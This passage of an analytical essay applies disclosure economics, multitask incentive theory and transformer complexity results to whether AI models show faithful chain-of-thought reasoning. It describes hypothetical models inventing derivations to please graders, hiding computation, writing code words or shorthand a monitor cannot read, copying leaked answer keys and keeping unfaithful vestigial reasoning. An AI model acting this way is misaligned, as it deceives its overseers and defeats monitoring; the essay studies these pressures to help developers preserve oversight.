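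Grossman offers a partial remedy for facts that nobody can check directly. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down. If worse cars break down more often, a warranty against breakdowns can replace proof of quality. When buyers dislike risk, they are suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty, much as they would be of a seller who stays silent. Some claims about reasoning, including the factor ratings described in the previous section, also have consequences that a checker can test.

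#### When the reader can take in only part

Milgrom's first proof assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, as if the salesman could prove the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a second version, the buyer can see only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each unseen piece is no better than the worst one shown.

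Suppose a product has test scores of 9, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the buyer can take in only two. The salesman shows the 9 and the 8. The buyer can conclude only that the other four scores are at most 8, although their average is 3.5.

A grader that reads a short summary of a long chain of thought is in a similar position. If the reward depends on the summary, training favors summaries that contain the most impressive steps, even when every step in them is real. The grader would have to allow for the omitted steps being less impressive, or choose which steps to inspect, as in the audits of the previous section.

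### When showing the work costs something

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost of disclosure, c. The lecture slides by Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derive the result for buyers who are neutral toward risk. A seller discloses only if the quality minus c is at least the price for silence. The cutoff T, above which sellers disclose, therefore satisfies

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

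The left side is what a seller at the cutoff keeps after disclosing. The right side is the average quality of sellers below the cutoff, which is what buyers pay a seller who stays silent. If quality is equally likely to be any value between 1 and 4, that average is (1 + T)/2, so T = 1 + 2c. At a cost of 0.5, sellers with quality below 2 stay silent and receive 1.5. A seller of quality 2 also keeps 1.5 after paying to disclose. Once the cost reaches 1.5, no seller gains by disclosing.

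Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure* that the cutoff in Verrecchia's model rises with the cost of disclosure. Richarson also describes a later result by Verrecchia in which more precise information lowers the cutoff, because withholding it harms the firm more.

With only four possible qualities, the same cost can support more than one outcome:

| Silent qualities | Price for silence | Costs that support this outcome |
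|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Up to 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| All four | 2.5 | 1.5 or more |

For example, if disclosing costs 0.75, a seller of quality 2 keeps 1.25 after disclosing. If buyers expect only quality 1 to stay silent, they pay a silent seller 1, so the quality 2 seller discloses, as they expected. If buyers expect quality 2 to stay silent as well, they pay a silent seller 1.5, so the quality 2 seller stays silent, again as they expected.

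Smith shows that when two such outcomes exist, no seller prefers the one with more disclosure. Disclosure doesn't change the average price, so sellers as a group lose whatever it costs them. This calculation leaves out that a model's overseer can use the reasoning to find mistakes and misconduct.

A model that discloses its reasoning may face a length penalty or a token limit. The two ways of discounting silence can then give different results. Suppose disclosing reduces the model's reward by 0.75, and the developer starts with a reward of 2.5 for silence, then repeatedly resets it to the average quality of silent responses. At first, the model discloses only when its response has quality 4. The reward for silence then falls to 2, so the model also discloses at quality 3, and the reward for silence falls to 1.5. The process stops there because disclosing at quality 2 would earn only 1.25.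 If the developer instead fixes the reward for silence at 1, the model also discloses at quality 2.

Some disclosures take the reader a lot of work to understand. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research would matter to a patient, but who might need to teach the patient four years of medicine to explain it. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is easy to say but hard to check. A capable model with a weaker grader has a similar choice, and full disclosure may do little good if the grader can't follow it.

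### When there may be nothing to show

Unraveling also requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, as Smith presents it, the seller lacks the information with some probability and cannot prove that. A silent seller may be hiding bad news or have no news at all. Sellers without information have average quality, so their presence raises the price buyers will pay a silent seller, and sellers with bad news can get that price by staying silent too.

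Suppose that 20% of sellers in the four-quality example have no proof. If only those with proof of quality 1 hide it, they make up another 20% of all sellers (a quarter of the remaining 80%). Half of the silent sellers are then hiding proof of quality 1, and the other half have no proof and an average quality of 2.5, so buyers pay 1.75. A seller with proof of quality 1 gains 0.75 by hiding it, while one with proof of quality 2 still does better by disclosing. If half of all sellers have no proof, those with proof of quality 2 hide it too, and the price for silence is about 2.17. Sellers with proof of quality 3 or 4 always disclose it, because the price for silence stays below the average quality of 2.5 however common missing proof becomes.

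In this model the buyers are as skeptical as they should be. Silence pays because some of it is innocent.

A language model may well be in the position of the seller without proof. It may reach an answer through internal computation that it cannot put into words, and a grader cannot easily tell this from concealment. At a 20% rate of innocent silence, a grader that scores silence at its true average quality of 1.75 rewards some hiding. Scoring silence at 1 removes the gain from hiding but scores responses with nothing to report too low, since their average quality is 2.5.

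A seller in Dye's model has to accept such a loss because sellers cannot forge proof, but an AI model can invent reasoning steps. The more heavily a grader discounts silence, the more a model that cannot report its computation gains by making up a derivation. A heavy discount is therefore safest where the grader can detect invented steps, or where the model could not solve the problem without writing real ones.

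### Whether people are skeptical enough

Even when the other assumptions hold, unraveling depends on how receivers interpret silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. Senders chose whether to disclose private information, and receivers then acted on what they had or hadn't learned. The researchers also asked both groups about their beliefs, which helps show whether senders misjudged the receivers or correctly predicted that they would be lenient.

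Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, so the senders' withholding was, on the whole, a correct response to them.

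In the four-quality example, a small error by buyers can stop the process early. If they pay 2.2 for silence, sellers of quality 1 and 2 both stay silent, and buyers overpay by 0.7 on average. A grader trained on human judgments could pick up the same leniency, though the experiment did not involve models. The role of feedback in the experiment suggests that a developer should regularly show the grader what the silent responses it graded turned out to contain, instead of relying on telling it to be suspicious.

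Real companies sometimes disclose more than the theory predicts. Smith notes that managers often announce bad news, and cites a study in which Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found more bad-news forecasts than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear a lawsuit if they delay. These motives are weaker or absent when training scores each response separately, because hiding a mistake in one response doesn't lower the AI model's score on the next.

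### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Rewarding disclosure directly can create a different problem if the grader can measure only part of the desired behavior. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study an employer (the principal) whose worker (the agent) divides effort among several tasks. Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Such pay encourages teachers to teach tested skills, but critics feared that they would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

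Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more measured work and B₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. Let k be the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the measurement is exact, or the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for measured work is

B₁ − kB₂

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation, k is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio that describes how the worker's cost of effort on one task depends on effort on the other. If the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the rate is closer to zero.

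Suppose both kinds of work are worth 1 per unit. If neither affects the other, k is 0 and the best rate is 1. If each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other kind, the best rate drops to 0.5. If the unmeasured work is then worth 3 per unit instead of 1, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is valuable. If each unit of measured work instead adds half a unit of the other kind, and both are worth 1, the best rate is 1.5.

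In a stronger version, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and both tasks draw on the same supply of attention. Any bonus for finishing on time then moves all of the contractor's attention to that task, so the best contract is a fixed fee. This holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, but it assumes the contractor will do some good work without a bonus.

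Incentives in fast-food chains fit the theory, though they don't rule out other explanations. Franchise owners paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that an owner also benefits from the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas strong sales incentives would lead a manager to neglect it.

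For a model, the measured task may be producing steps that a judge likes, and the unmeasured task may be reporting what determined the answer. A model doesn't get tired, but the two tasks can still compete because one piece of text often can't do both. In the leaked-key case, the judge gives its highest score to an invented derivation, so a stronger reward for good-looking steps displaces the honest report. The contractor example shows that the model's indifference to risk doesn't help.

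Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily have this effect. If the model needs its written steps to reach the answer, correctness and real reasoning support each other, so k is negative. If it can reach the answer without writing the steps, k is about 0.

The fixed fee roughly corresponds to giving no reward for how the reasoning looks. The contractor's willingness to work without a bonus then corresponds to the model's existing tendency to write honest reasoning, which training may preserve or erode.

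Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A developer can imitate this by rewarding separate parts of a model's output separately. This separates the tasks less completely than using two workers does, because the same weights produce both parts and training on one can change the other.

### Watching the work or its results

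A grader may also cause harm by rewarding work that looks competent. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies an expert who wants to appear competent to an employer. It compares an employer who sees only whether the expert's decision succeeded with one who also sees the decision itself.

His numerical example can be restated with weather forecasters. Storms and calm days are equally likely, and so are good and bad forecasters. A good forecaster's evidence always points to a storm when one is coming, but on calm days it is a coin toss. A bad forecaster's evidence is always a coin toss. Forecasters don't know which kind they are.

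Suppose the employer sees each forecast and expects the forecaster to follow the evidence. The employer's belief that the forecaster is good then depends on the forecast and the weather:

| Forecast | Storm comes | Calm day |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Calm | 0 | 1/2 |

Forecasting a storm never hurts the forecaster's reputation and improves it whenever a storm comes. The forecaster therefore has a reason to predict a storm even when the evidence points to a calm day. So the forecaster stops following the evidence and ends up giving the same forecast every day. That forecast is right half the time, and the employer learns nothing from it about the forecaster's ability.

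If the employer sees only whether the forecast was right, the forecaster looks best by being right as often as possible, which means following the evidence and succeeding 5/8 of the time. The employer's belief that the forecaster is good rises to 3/5 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure (not the 2/5 that Prat prints).

The employer sees the consequences in both cases, so the harm comes from letting it see the action as well. This harm would not occur if good forecasters also judged calm days correctly at least 75% of the time. They could then follow their evidence while the employer watched, and seeing the forecasts would help the employer identify them. Prat also shows that the more reliably the employer observes consequences, the more often it can observe actions without causing conformity, because a forecaster who ignores good evidence risks a visible failure.

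He finds some support in a study of American investment funds. Pension funds, whose professional clients discuss strategy with the managers, performed worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about what caused the gap in performance.

One assumption behind the result is that the employer can't write a contract that ties pay to everything it observes. Prat cites work by Holmström showing that when such contracts are possible, more information about the agent never hurts the employer. A developer writes the reward rule, and can give a reasoning step no weight or check it against the outcome. But the danger returns if the rule scores how expert the reasoning looks. A process reward model trained mostly on standard solutions may give a low score to an unusual method that works, and training then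 favors the standard one.

The forecaster has to act on the conventional choice, but a model may be able to use its own method while writing out the conventional one. Its written reasoning would then become less faithful with no change in accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss this.

Prat's employer benefits from promising not to look at the expert's action, but the promise is hard to keep because looking is always useful once the expert has acted. A developer has the easier option of reading the reasoning without basing rewards on it. This works only if what the developer reads doesn't influence later training decisions. For example, discarding every version of a model whose reasoning looks bad would bring back some of the pressure to conform.

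## When rewarding correct answers alone makes written steps necessary

Outcome supervision, which rewards only correct answers, gives a model the same reward for showing its work as for hiding it, unless the model can't reach the answer without writing. In that case, the developer needs no audit, fine or bonus to make it write. How often this happens depends on how much a model can compute before it writes anything.

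### What a model can compute in one pass

Theorists compare a transformer's fixed stack of layers to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn true-or-false inputs into one output. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many of those gates a signal passes through on the longest route across the circuit, and so how many operations have to happen one after another.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their size grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (true if more than half its inputs are true), with no limit on the number of inputs. These circuits can count, multiply and add long lists of numbers, because that work can happen in parallel. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without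 a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

Long serial problems seem to lie outside TC⁰. One example is working out the final order of five cups after n shuffles. This problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class for circuits with two-input gates and a depth that can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem in one pass for every number of shuffles.

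*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for a more restricted model without relying on such a conjecture. If a transformer stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds after every addition, one pass can only solve problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. The cup problem and the problem of deciding whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s are both provably outside AC⁰.

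### What written steps add

A transformer can read back what it writes. Li, Liu and colleagues use this to prove that a transformer with T written steps can imitate any circuit with T gates. At each step, the transformer looks up the inputs to the next gate, computes the gate's output and writes it down.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can solve. For an input of length n, their results are:

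| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| About n | All regular languages, including the cup problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading the input once. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

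A logarithmic number of steps adds little because a circuit can try every possible chain of thought at once. With an input of 1,024 tokens, ten yes-or-no steps allow only 1,024 different chains, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. With 1,024 steps, there are far too many chains to check this way.

The limits on what transformers can do hold for a wide range of designs. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also assume slightly unusual versions of attention and normalization.

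### Following pointers through a graph

Take eight numbered points joined by arrows into two separate chains, with the arrows listed in random order:

8→4, 3→7, 2→8, 1→6, 5→2, 7→1

A model has to find where the chain of arrows starting from 3 ends. Only 4 and 6 have no arrow leaving them, so the model can narrow the answer to these two in one pass and guess correctly half the time. To do better, it has to find out which of them is connected to 3. If it can write, it can follow the arrows with one lookup per step, writing 7, then 1, then 6.

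A model can also follow several arrows without writing out the steps. The fastest approach is to double the distance in each round, first linking every point to the one two arrows ahead, then combining those links to reach four ahead, then eight. Three rounds cover 8 arrows and ten rounds cover 1,024. Adding layers therefore greatly extends how far the model can reach, but any fixed number of layers has a limit.

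*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on a relative of the cup problem. The model had to give the result of a sequence of rotations, with 60 possible answers. Small transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 rotations in one pass. Four-layer models that learned to write the running result after every rotation solved every length tested, up to 128. Replacing the written results with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

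The same happened after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On sequences of 32 rotations, accuracy was 71% to 80% with the chain of thought and at most 1.9% without it. This fits a theorem in the same paper that no transformer, however it was trained, can do better than the best fixed-depth circuit if its chain of thought is replaced with something unrelated to it. Assuming again that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the transformer can then only guess on long rotation sequences.

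The theorem doesn't explain the whole drop. The models also fell to chance accuracy on sequences of 8 rotations, which a four-layer model can learn to track without writing steps. These models depended on written steps because of how they had learned the task, and further training could remove that kind of dependence.

He and colleagues also tested larger open models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Nobody knows how much of MATH-500 a single pass could solve in principle. The drop may overstate the need for writing, since filler is unfamiliar input for a model that normally reads its own reasoning. Retraining the models to answer directly, as Yu and colleagues did with their puzzles, would be a fairer test.

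### How training on final answers finds the steps

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simple case, rewarding a model only for correct answers trains it to write out steps. This isn't obvious, because the steps themselves are not rewarded.

The task is the two-chain puzzle, with n points in each chain. The model writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can reliably solve the puzzle for long chains, whether it answers immediately or after a fixed number of written steps. The proof represents each shuffle in the cup problem as arrows from the old positions to the new ones.

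If there is no limit on how much the model can write, one layer is enough. But more than one way of writing earns nearly full reward. The model can follow the arrows directly to the end, or move back and forth along the right chain for thousands of steps before it gets there, and the reward is the same.

#### Three numbers that determine the policy

Ran-Milo and colleagues study a single-layer linear transformer, which uses raw attention scores without converting them to shares that add up to 1. When the model is at a given point, it gives attention α to the arrow leaving that point, β to the arrow entering it and γ to every other arrow. The model then adds each arrow's attention to the scores of the two points the arrow joins.

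In the middle of a chain, the next point gets a score of α + γ, because it is on the arrow leaving the current point and on one other arrow. The previous point gets β + γ, and any other middle point gets 2γ. The probability of writing a point is proportional to e raised to its score, so these probabilities are in the ratio

e^α : e^β : e^γ

If α exceeds both β and γ by 5, the next point is about 148 times as likely as any other single middle point. Training therefore only has to raise α relative to β and γ, and the same three numbers apply all along the chain.

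The analysis assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for following arrows forward rather than backward, which pretraining might give it. It also assumes that training uses exact average gradients and changes only the attention scores.

#### Why training needs easy examples

If the model makes a long jump, meaning a move that changes its distance from an end by two or more, it becomes equally likely to finish at either end. Its average reward is then 0.5. Suppose, as a simplification, that each step goes forward with probability p and is otherwise a long jump. From k arrows away, the average reward is

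(1 + pᵏ)/2

A small increase in p raises this reward at a rate of kpᵏ⁻¹/2, which is the signal that training follows:

| Arrows from the end | Signal when p = 0.4 | Signal when p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 0.00005 | 6.1 |

At first, a hard example, which starts 14 arrows from the end, gives a signal about 10,000 times weaker than an easy one, which starts next to the end. A model that trains only on hard examples almost never completes the chain, so its reward looks like coin flips whatever it does. Easy examples raise p, and because the same p applies everywhere, the hard examples then start to give a strong signal.

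The full proofs include backward steps and reach the same conclusion. Suppose a share c of the training examples start within some fixed distance of the end, and the rest start far away. After a training time proportional to n²/(cε²), each step goes forward with probability at least 1 − ε, even from starting distances that never appeared in training. Completing a chain of n points reliably requires ε to be around 1/n or smaller, so the required training time grows roughly as n⁴/c, which is slow but still polynomial.

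If every example starts more than a given fraction of the chain's length from the end, training barely changes the model's behavior for a time that grows exponentially with n. Writing the steps is still the optimal strategy, but training doesn't find it in a practical amount of time. The requirement that the remaining examples be far away is probably an artifact of the proof, since training also succeeds with examples of intermediate difficulty.

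#### Experiments on chains and equations

Ran-Milo and colleagues first trained single-layer models on the puzzle without most of the simplifying assumptions. With chains of 12 points, the models got 99.3% of answers right and followed the arrows directly in 94.2% of cases, so about 5% of the answers were correct without a complete set of steps. In another experiment, models trained only on examples within four arrows of the end solved every test example, including those 11 arrows away.

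They then trained two ordinary language models with 3 billion parameters on shuffled lists of equations. Each equation gave the value of one variable, either 0 or 1, in terms of up to two others. They tested the models only on the hardest problems, which required a path of 14 dependent calculations.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels | 96.2% | 99.3% |
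| Easier levels only | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Every answer is 0 or 1, so random guessing would score about 50%, and the models that trained only on the hardest problems did little better. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen reached 96.8% with three difficulty levels spread from easy to hard, but only 52.9% with three levels that were all hard.

On a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, Ran-Milo and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify 100 correct solutions. It classified 98 as tracing the chain back from the target and then calculating forward. This shows that the solutions described a sensible method, but not that the model that wrote them relied on it, because GPT-5.1 had only the text. The prompt also told the models to show their reasoning, and part of the reward was for following the required format. The experiments are therefore good evidence that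 rewarding answers can make written steps more accurate, but weaker evidence that it makes a model start writing them.

### When every token costs reward

Writing has been free so far. Suppose the developer subtracts a penalty λ for each token of reasoning. Writing is then the better strategy when

accuracy with writing − accuracy without writing > λ × number of tokens

Suppose a model gets 95% of answers right with 400 tokens of reasoning and 60% with none. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, reasoning raises the expected reward by 0.35, so writing it out is the better strategy as long as the length penalty is below 0.35/400, or 0.000875 per token.

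The model may have other options than writing everything or nothing. Suppose it can also reach 85% with 150 tokens. The average rewards are then:

| Penalty per token | 400 tokens | 150 tokens | No tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.0005 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

At a penalty of 0.0005, the full reasoning still earns more reward than no reasoning, but the shorter version earns the most. In general, extra reasoning is worth writing only if it increases accuracy by more than it increases the penalty.

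Averages can also hide which problems the model writes steps for. The same 95% and 60% could come from a set of half easy and half hard problems, where the model gets every easy one right with or without writing, and writing raises its accuracy on the hard ones from 20% to 90%. With any penalty above zero, the model's best strategy is to write nothing on the easy problems and to keep writing on the hard ones, where the gain is 0.70, until the penalty reaches 0.00175. A developer who saw only the averages would expect the model to stop writing on all problems at half that penalty.

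A length penalty also rewards shorthand. If the model can reach the same 95% accuracy with 100 tokens of private abbreviations, its reward at a penalty of 0.0005 per token is 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the readable version. The model still needs to write out its steps, but this doesn't ensure that a reader can understand them.

### What the need to write doesn't secure

Whether written steps are necessary depends on the model and the task. Suppose a newer version of the model in the example gets 85% right without writing. The gain from writing falls to 0.10 and the break-even penalty to 0.00025 per token. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, writing used to earn more reward than answering directly, but now it earns less. Frontier models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning.

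The proofs also apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and they don't establish how long that is for a particular model. The serial steps they require don't have to be text. Some experimental models feed their internal state back in as a list of numbers instead of a word. If such a model can repeat this as often as a problem requires, it can do the serial work without producing anything an overseer can read.

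Shortcuts are a more immediate problem. Copying a leaked answer takes one lookup, so a model that has found the answer key doesn't need to write out any reasoning, even if solving the problem honestly would take hundreds of steps.

Even when a model has to write, the reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In the pointer puzzle, the model could replace every number with a code word and follow the chain just as well. If the text uses the original numbers, a checker can easily verify it by looking up each step separately, without following the chain from the start. But only the developer benefits from that. There is also a formal proof that needing to write doesn't guarantee that the writing will be useful to a monitor.

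The steps may also be incomplete. A model that can follow ten arrows silently could write down only every tenth point. He and colleagues found that small models have trouble learning to do this. Models that wrote the running result less often than once per rotation stayed at chance, even though models with the same number of layers could track about 30 rotations in one pass. The limit seems to come from the training rather than the models, so larger models or better training could overcome it.

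### Text that no longer does any work

Outcome rewards can also preserve reasoning that the model no longer uses, sometimes called *vestigial reasoning*. This happens because reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful response more likely, including text that had no effect on the answer.

Suppose a model decides on loan applications, and a hidden rule rewards it for approving Canadians and rejecting everyone else. Early in training, it mentions the applicant's nationality in 30% of its attempts. It is right 90% of the time when it does and 55% of the time when it doesn't, so its average reward is 0.655. Attempts that mention nationality score 0.245 above that average, so training makes them more common.

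Meanwhile, the model is learning to decide directly from the nationality in the application. Once it is right 99% of the time whether or not it mentions nationality, mentioning it no longer gives any advantage, but the model may keep doing so at the rate it had reached by then. Deleting the written reasoning would hardly change the decisions.

The leftover text in this example is true, but it can be false when the rule is less intuitive. Suppose the rule is to approve applicants with a negative income. A model that mentions income will almost always treat a high income as a reason to approve, and will usually be wrong. Attempts that give another reason, such as the purpose of the loan, will be right more often, so training reinforces them. The model learns to give reasons that have nothing to do with its decisions, even though no one rewarded it for hiding anything and the text contains no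 secret message.

Long reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model needs to reason in writing. Removing the text and checking the answers is a better test, but the result depends on how the developer edits the text. When He and colleagues shuffled the sentences of finished solutions to math problems, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points. The finished text usually stated the answer somewhere, so the model only had to find it. The order of the steps may still have mattered when the model wrote them.

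A small length penalty would tend to remove vestigial text, because that text lowers the reward without improving accuracy. In the loan example, the model would probably end up writing nothing, and the developer would lose an unreliable but possibly useful record of what the model used to consider. The same penalty would also favor shorthand on problems where the model still has to write.

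## Theorems comparing step rewards with final-answer rewards

A final-answer reward gives a single number for a whole solution, so the learner has to work out which steps earned it. Step rewards provide that information directly, but someone has to judge every step. Several theorems assume that the model writes out its steps and compare how many solutions it needs, with each kind of reward, to learn to write good steps. Related mathematics shows when a step reward can change which policy is best, and so whether it can make showing the work optimal.

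### The formal setting

A solution has H steps. At step h the model is in a state s_h, takes an action a_h and earns a reward r(s_h, a_h). For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next line. The final reward is the sum

R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

The learner sees every term of this sum under process supervision, but only the total, R, under outcome supervision. Suppose each correct step of the pencil problem is worth 1/3, and a model writes 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 6 = 42 and 42 ÷ 7 = 5. Under outcome supervision, the learner sees all three lines and the total reward of 2/3, but not which line was wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) points out that the steps are visible under both kinds of supervision, and that outcome supervision leaves out only their labels.

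### Recovering step rewards from totals

The total rewards for several solutions can reveal the reward for each step. If steps A and B together earn 1, B and C earn 1, and A and C earn 2, then A and C are worth 1 each and B is worth 0. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, do this on a larger scale with least squares. From a set of candidate reward functions, they pick the one whose predicted totals have the smallest sum of squared differences from the recorded totals. A developer can then use that function to fill in the missing step rewards and apply any training method that requires them.

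Their theorem assumes that totals lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is among the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

J(π) is the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) is its average reward under the recovered step rewards. N is the number of candidate reward functions, and n is the number of recorded solutions. C, the *concentrability coefficient*, measures how well the data cover what π does. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data did. If π takes a step in half of its solutions and that step appears in 5% of the recorded ones, C is at least 10.

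For a given error, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C and to H³, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data. This is a large increase, but the usual fear was exponential growth. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, the data were collected by choosing every option with a coin flip, and π always takes the first option. If the state records only the step number, π takes each of its actions twice as often as the data do, so C is 2. But π's complete solution appears in only one of every 1,024 recorded attempts, so an analysis that compares whole solutions has to use a ratio of 1,024.

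Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is enough, using what they call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. The difficulty is that errors in the recovered rewards can cancel. Overrating one step by 0.3 and underrating the next by 0.3 gives the right total in the data, but perhaps not under a new policy that combines steps differently.

To see why this can't go badly wrong, suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out. The policy that produced the data chose the route out based only on the state, so the data contain all four combinations. The totals can be right for all four only if both routes in have the same error and both routes out have the opposite error. The totals will therefore still be right under a new policy that mixes the routes differently. The proof extends this argument to every step. States where the errors vary a lot must be rare in the data, and they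 are at most C times as common under the new policy.

#### Why language models are a hard case

This argument depends on different routes meeting in the same state, which never happens if the state is the entire text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a training method that treats each token as an action. The last state then contains the whole solution, so C becomes the ratio for whole solutions and, in the example, rises from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the training algorithms and not from a lack of information. That conclusion seems reasonable for a robot that often returns to the same position, but it is much less well supported for a chain of thought.

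One way around this is to treat texts with the same meaning as the same state, so that "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" count as one. Emadi does this and finds a different problem. When good and bad early steps lead to overlapping sets of later states, the final result carries little information about the early steps. In Emadi's model, each later step shrinks the signal by some factor. In an example about semiconductor wafers, where the factor is 0.85, 10,000 finished wafers are enough to judge stages up to about 47 from the end. This distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of wafers, so ten times as many would add only about 14 stages. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because in Emadi's setting C grows exponentially with the number of steps.

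### Learning from the model's own attempts

Jia and colleagues assume a fixed set of recorded solutions, but reinforcement learning usually lets the model produce new ones as it improves. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study this case. They replace C with *coverability*, the lowest value of C that any single source of data could achieve against every policy under consideration. Final rewards are then enough to get within ε of the best policy after roughly

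coverability × d × H³ / ε²

attempts, where d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. The candidates have to include good approximations of the true rewards and of the best achievable future reward, and be rich enough to express one-step updates of these estimates.

Fitting the step rewards first and then choosing the best policy under them can fail here. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example with two candidate reward functions:

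| Step | True rewards | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Second step, option A | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Second step, option B | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Option B gives a total of 0.39 under both candidates. A learner that settles on the wrong candidate ranks B highest, so it keeps choosing B and receiving the predicted 0.39. It never tries option A, whose total of 0.40 would reveal the mistake. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids this by fitting rewards and future values together and giving extra weight to optimistic combinations, which makes it more likely to try options that might be better.

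#### A problem where the total hides the signal

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which final rewards are exponentially worse than step rewards. The learner has to name a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. Let c be the alignment between the guess and the hidden direction, which is 1 for an exact match and 0 for a right angle. In one version, the first step gives an average reward of (1 + c)/3, plus a small bonus of (c − 2/3)/3 if c is above 2/3. The second step gives a reward of (1 − c)/3.

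| Alignment c | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

With step rewards, the learner can tell whether its guesses are getting closer to the correct direction, and it can find a nearly optimal policy in about d²/ε² attempts. The total reward doesn't provide this feedback because the two c terms cancel. The candidate directions are far enough apart that only the correct one earns the bonus, so all wrong guesses look the same. In 100 dimensions there can be more than 600 million candidates, and a learner that sees only totals can do little better than try them one at a time.

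This is consistent with the positive results in both papers. Each policy in the problem corresponds to a different direction, so no source of data can cover them all well, and coverability is as large as the number of candidates. Both upper bounds then become exponential. Step rewards avoid the need for coverage because they follow a simple pattern, which lets the learner infer the value of directions it has never tried, but adding the rewards together destroys that pattern.

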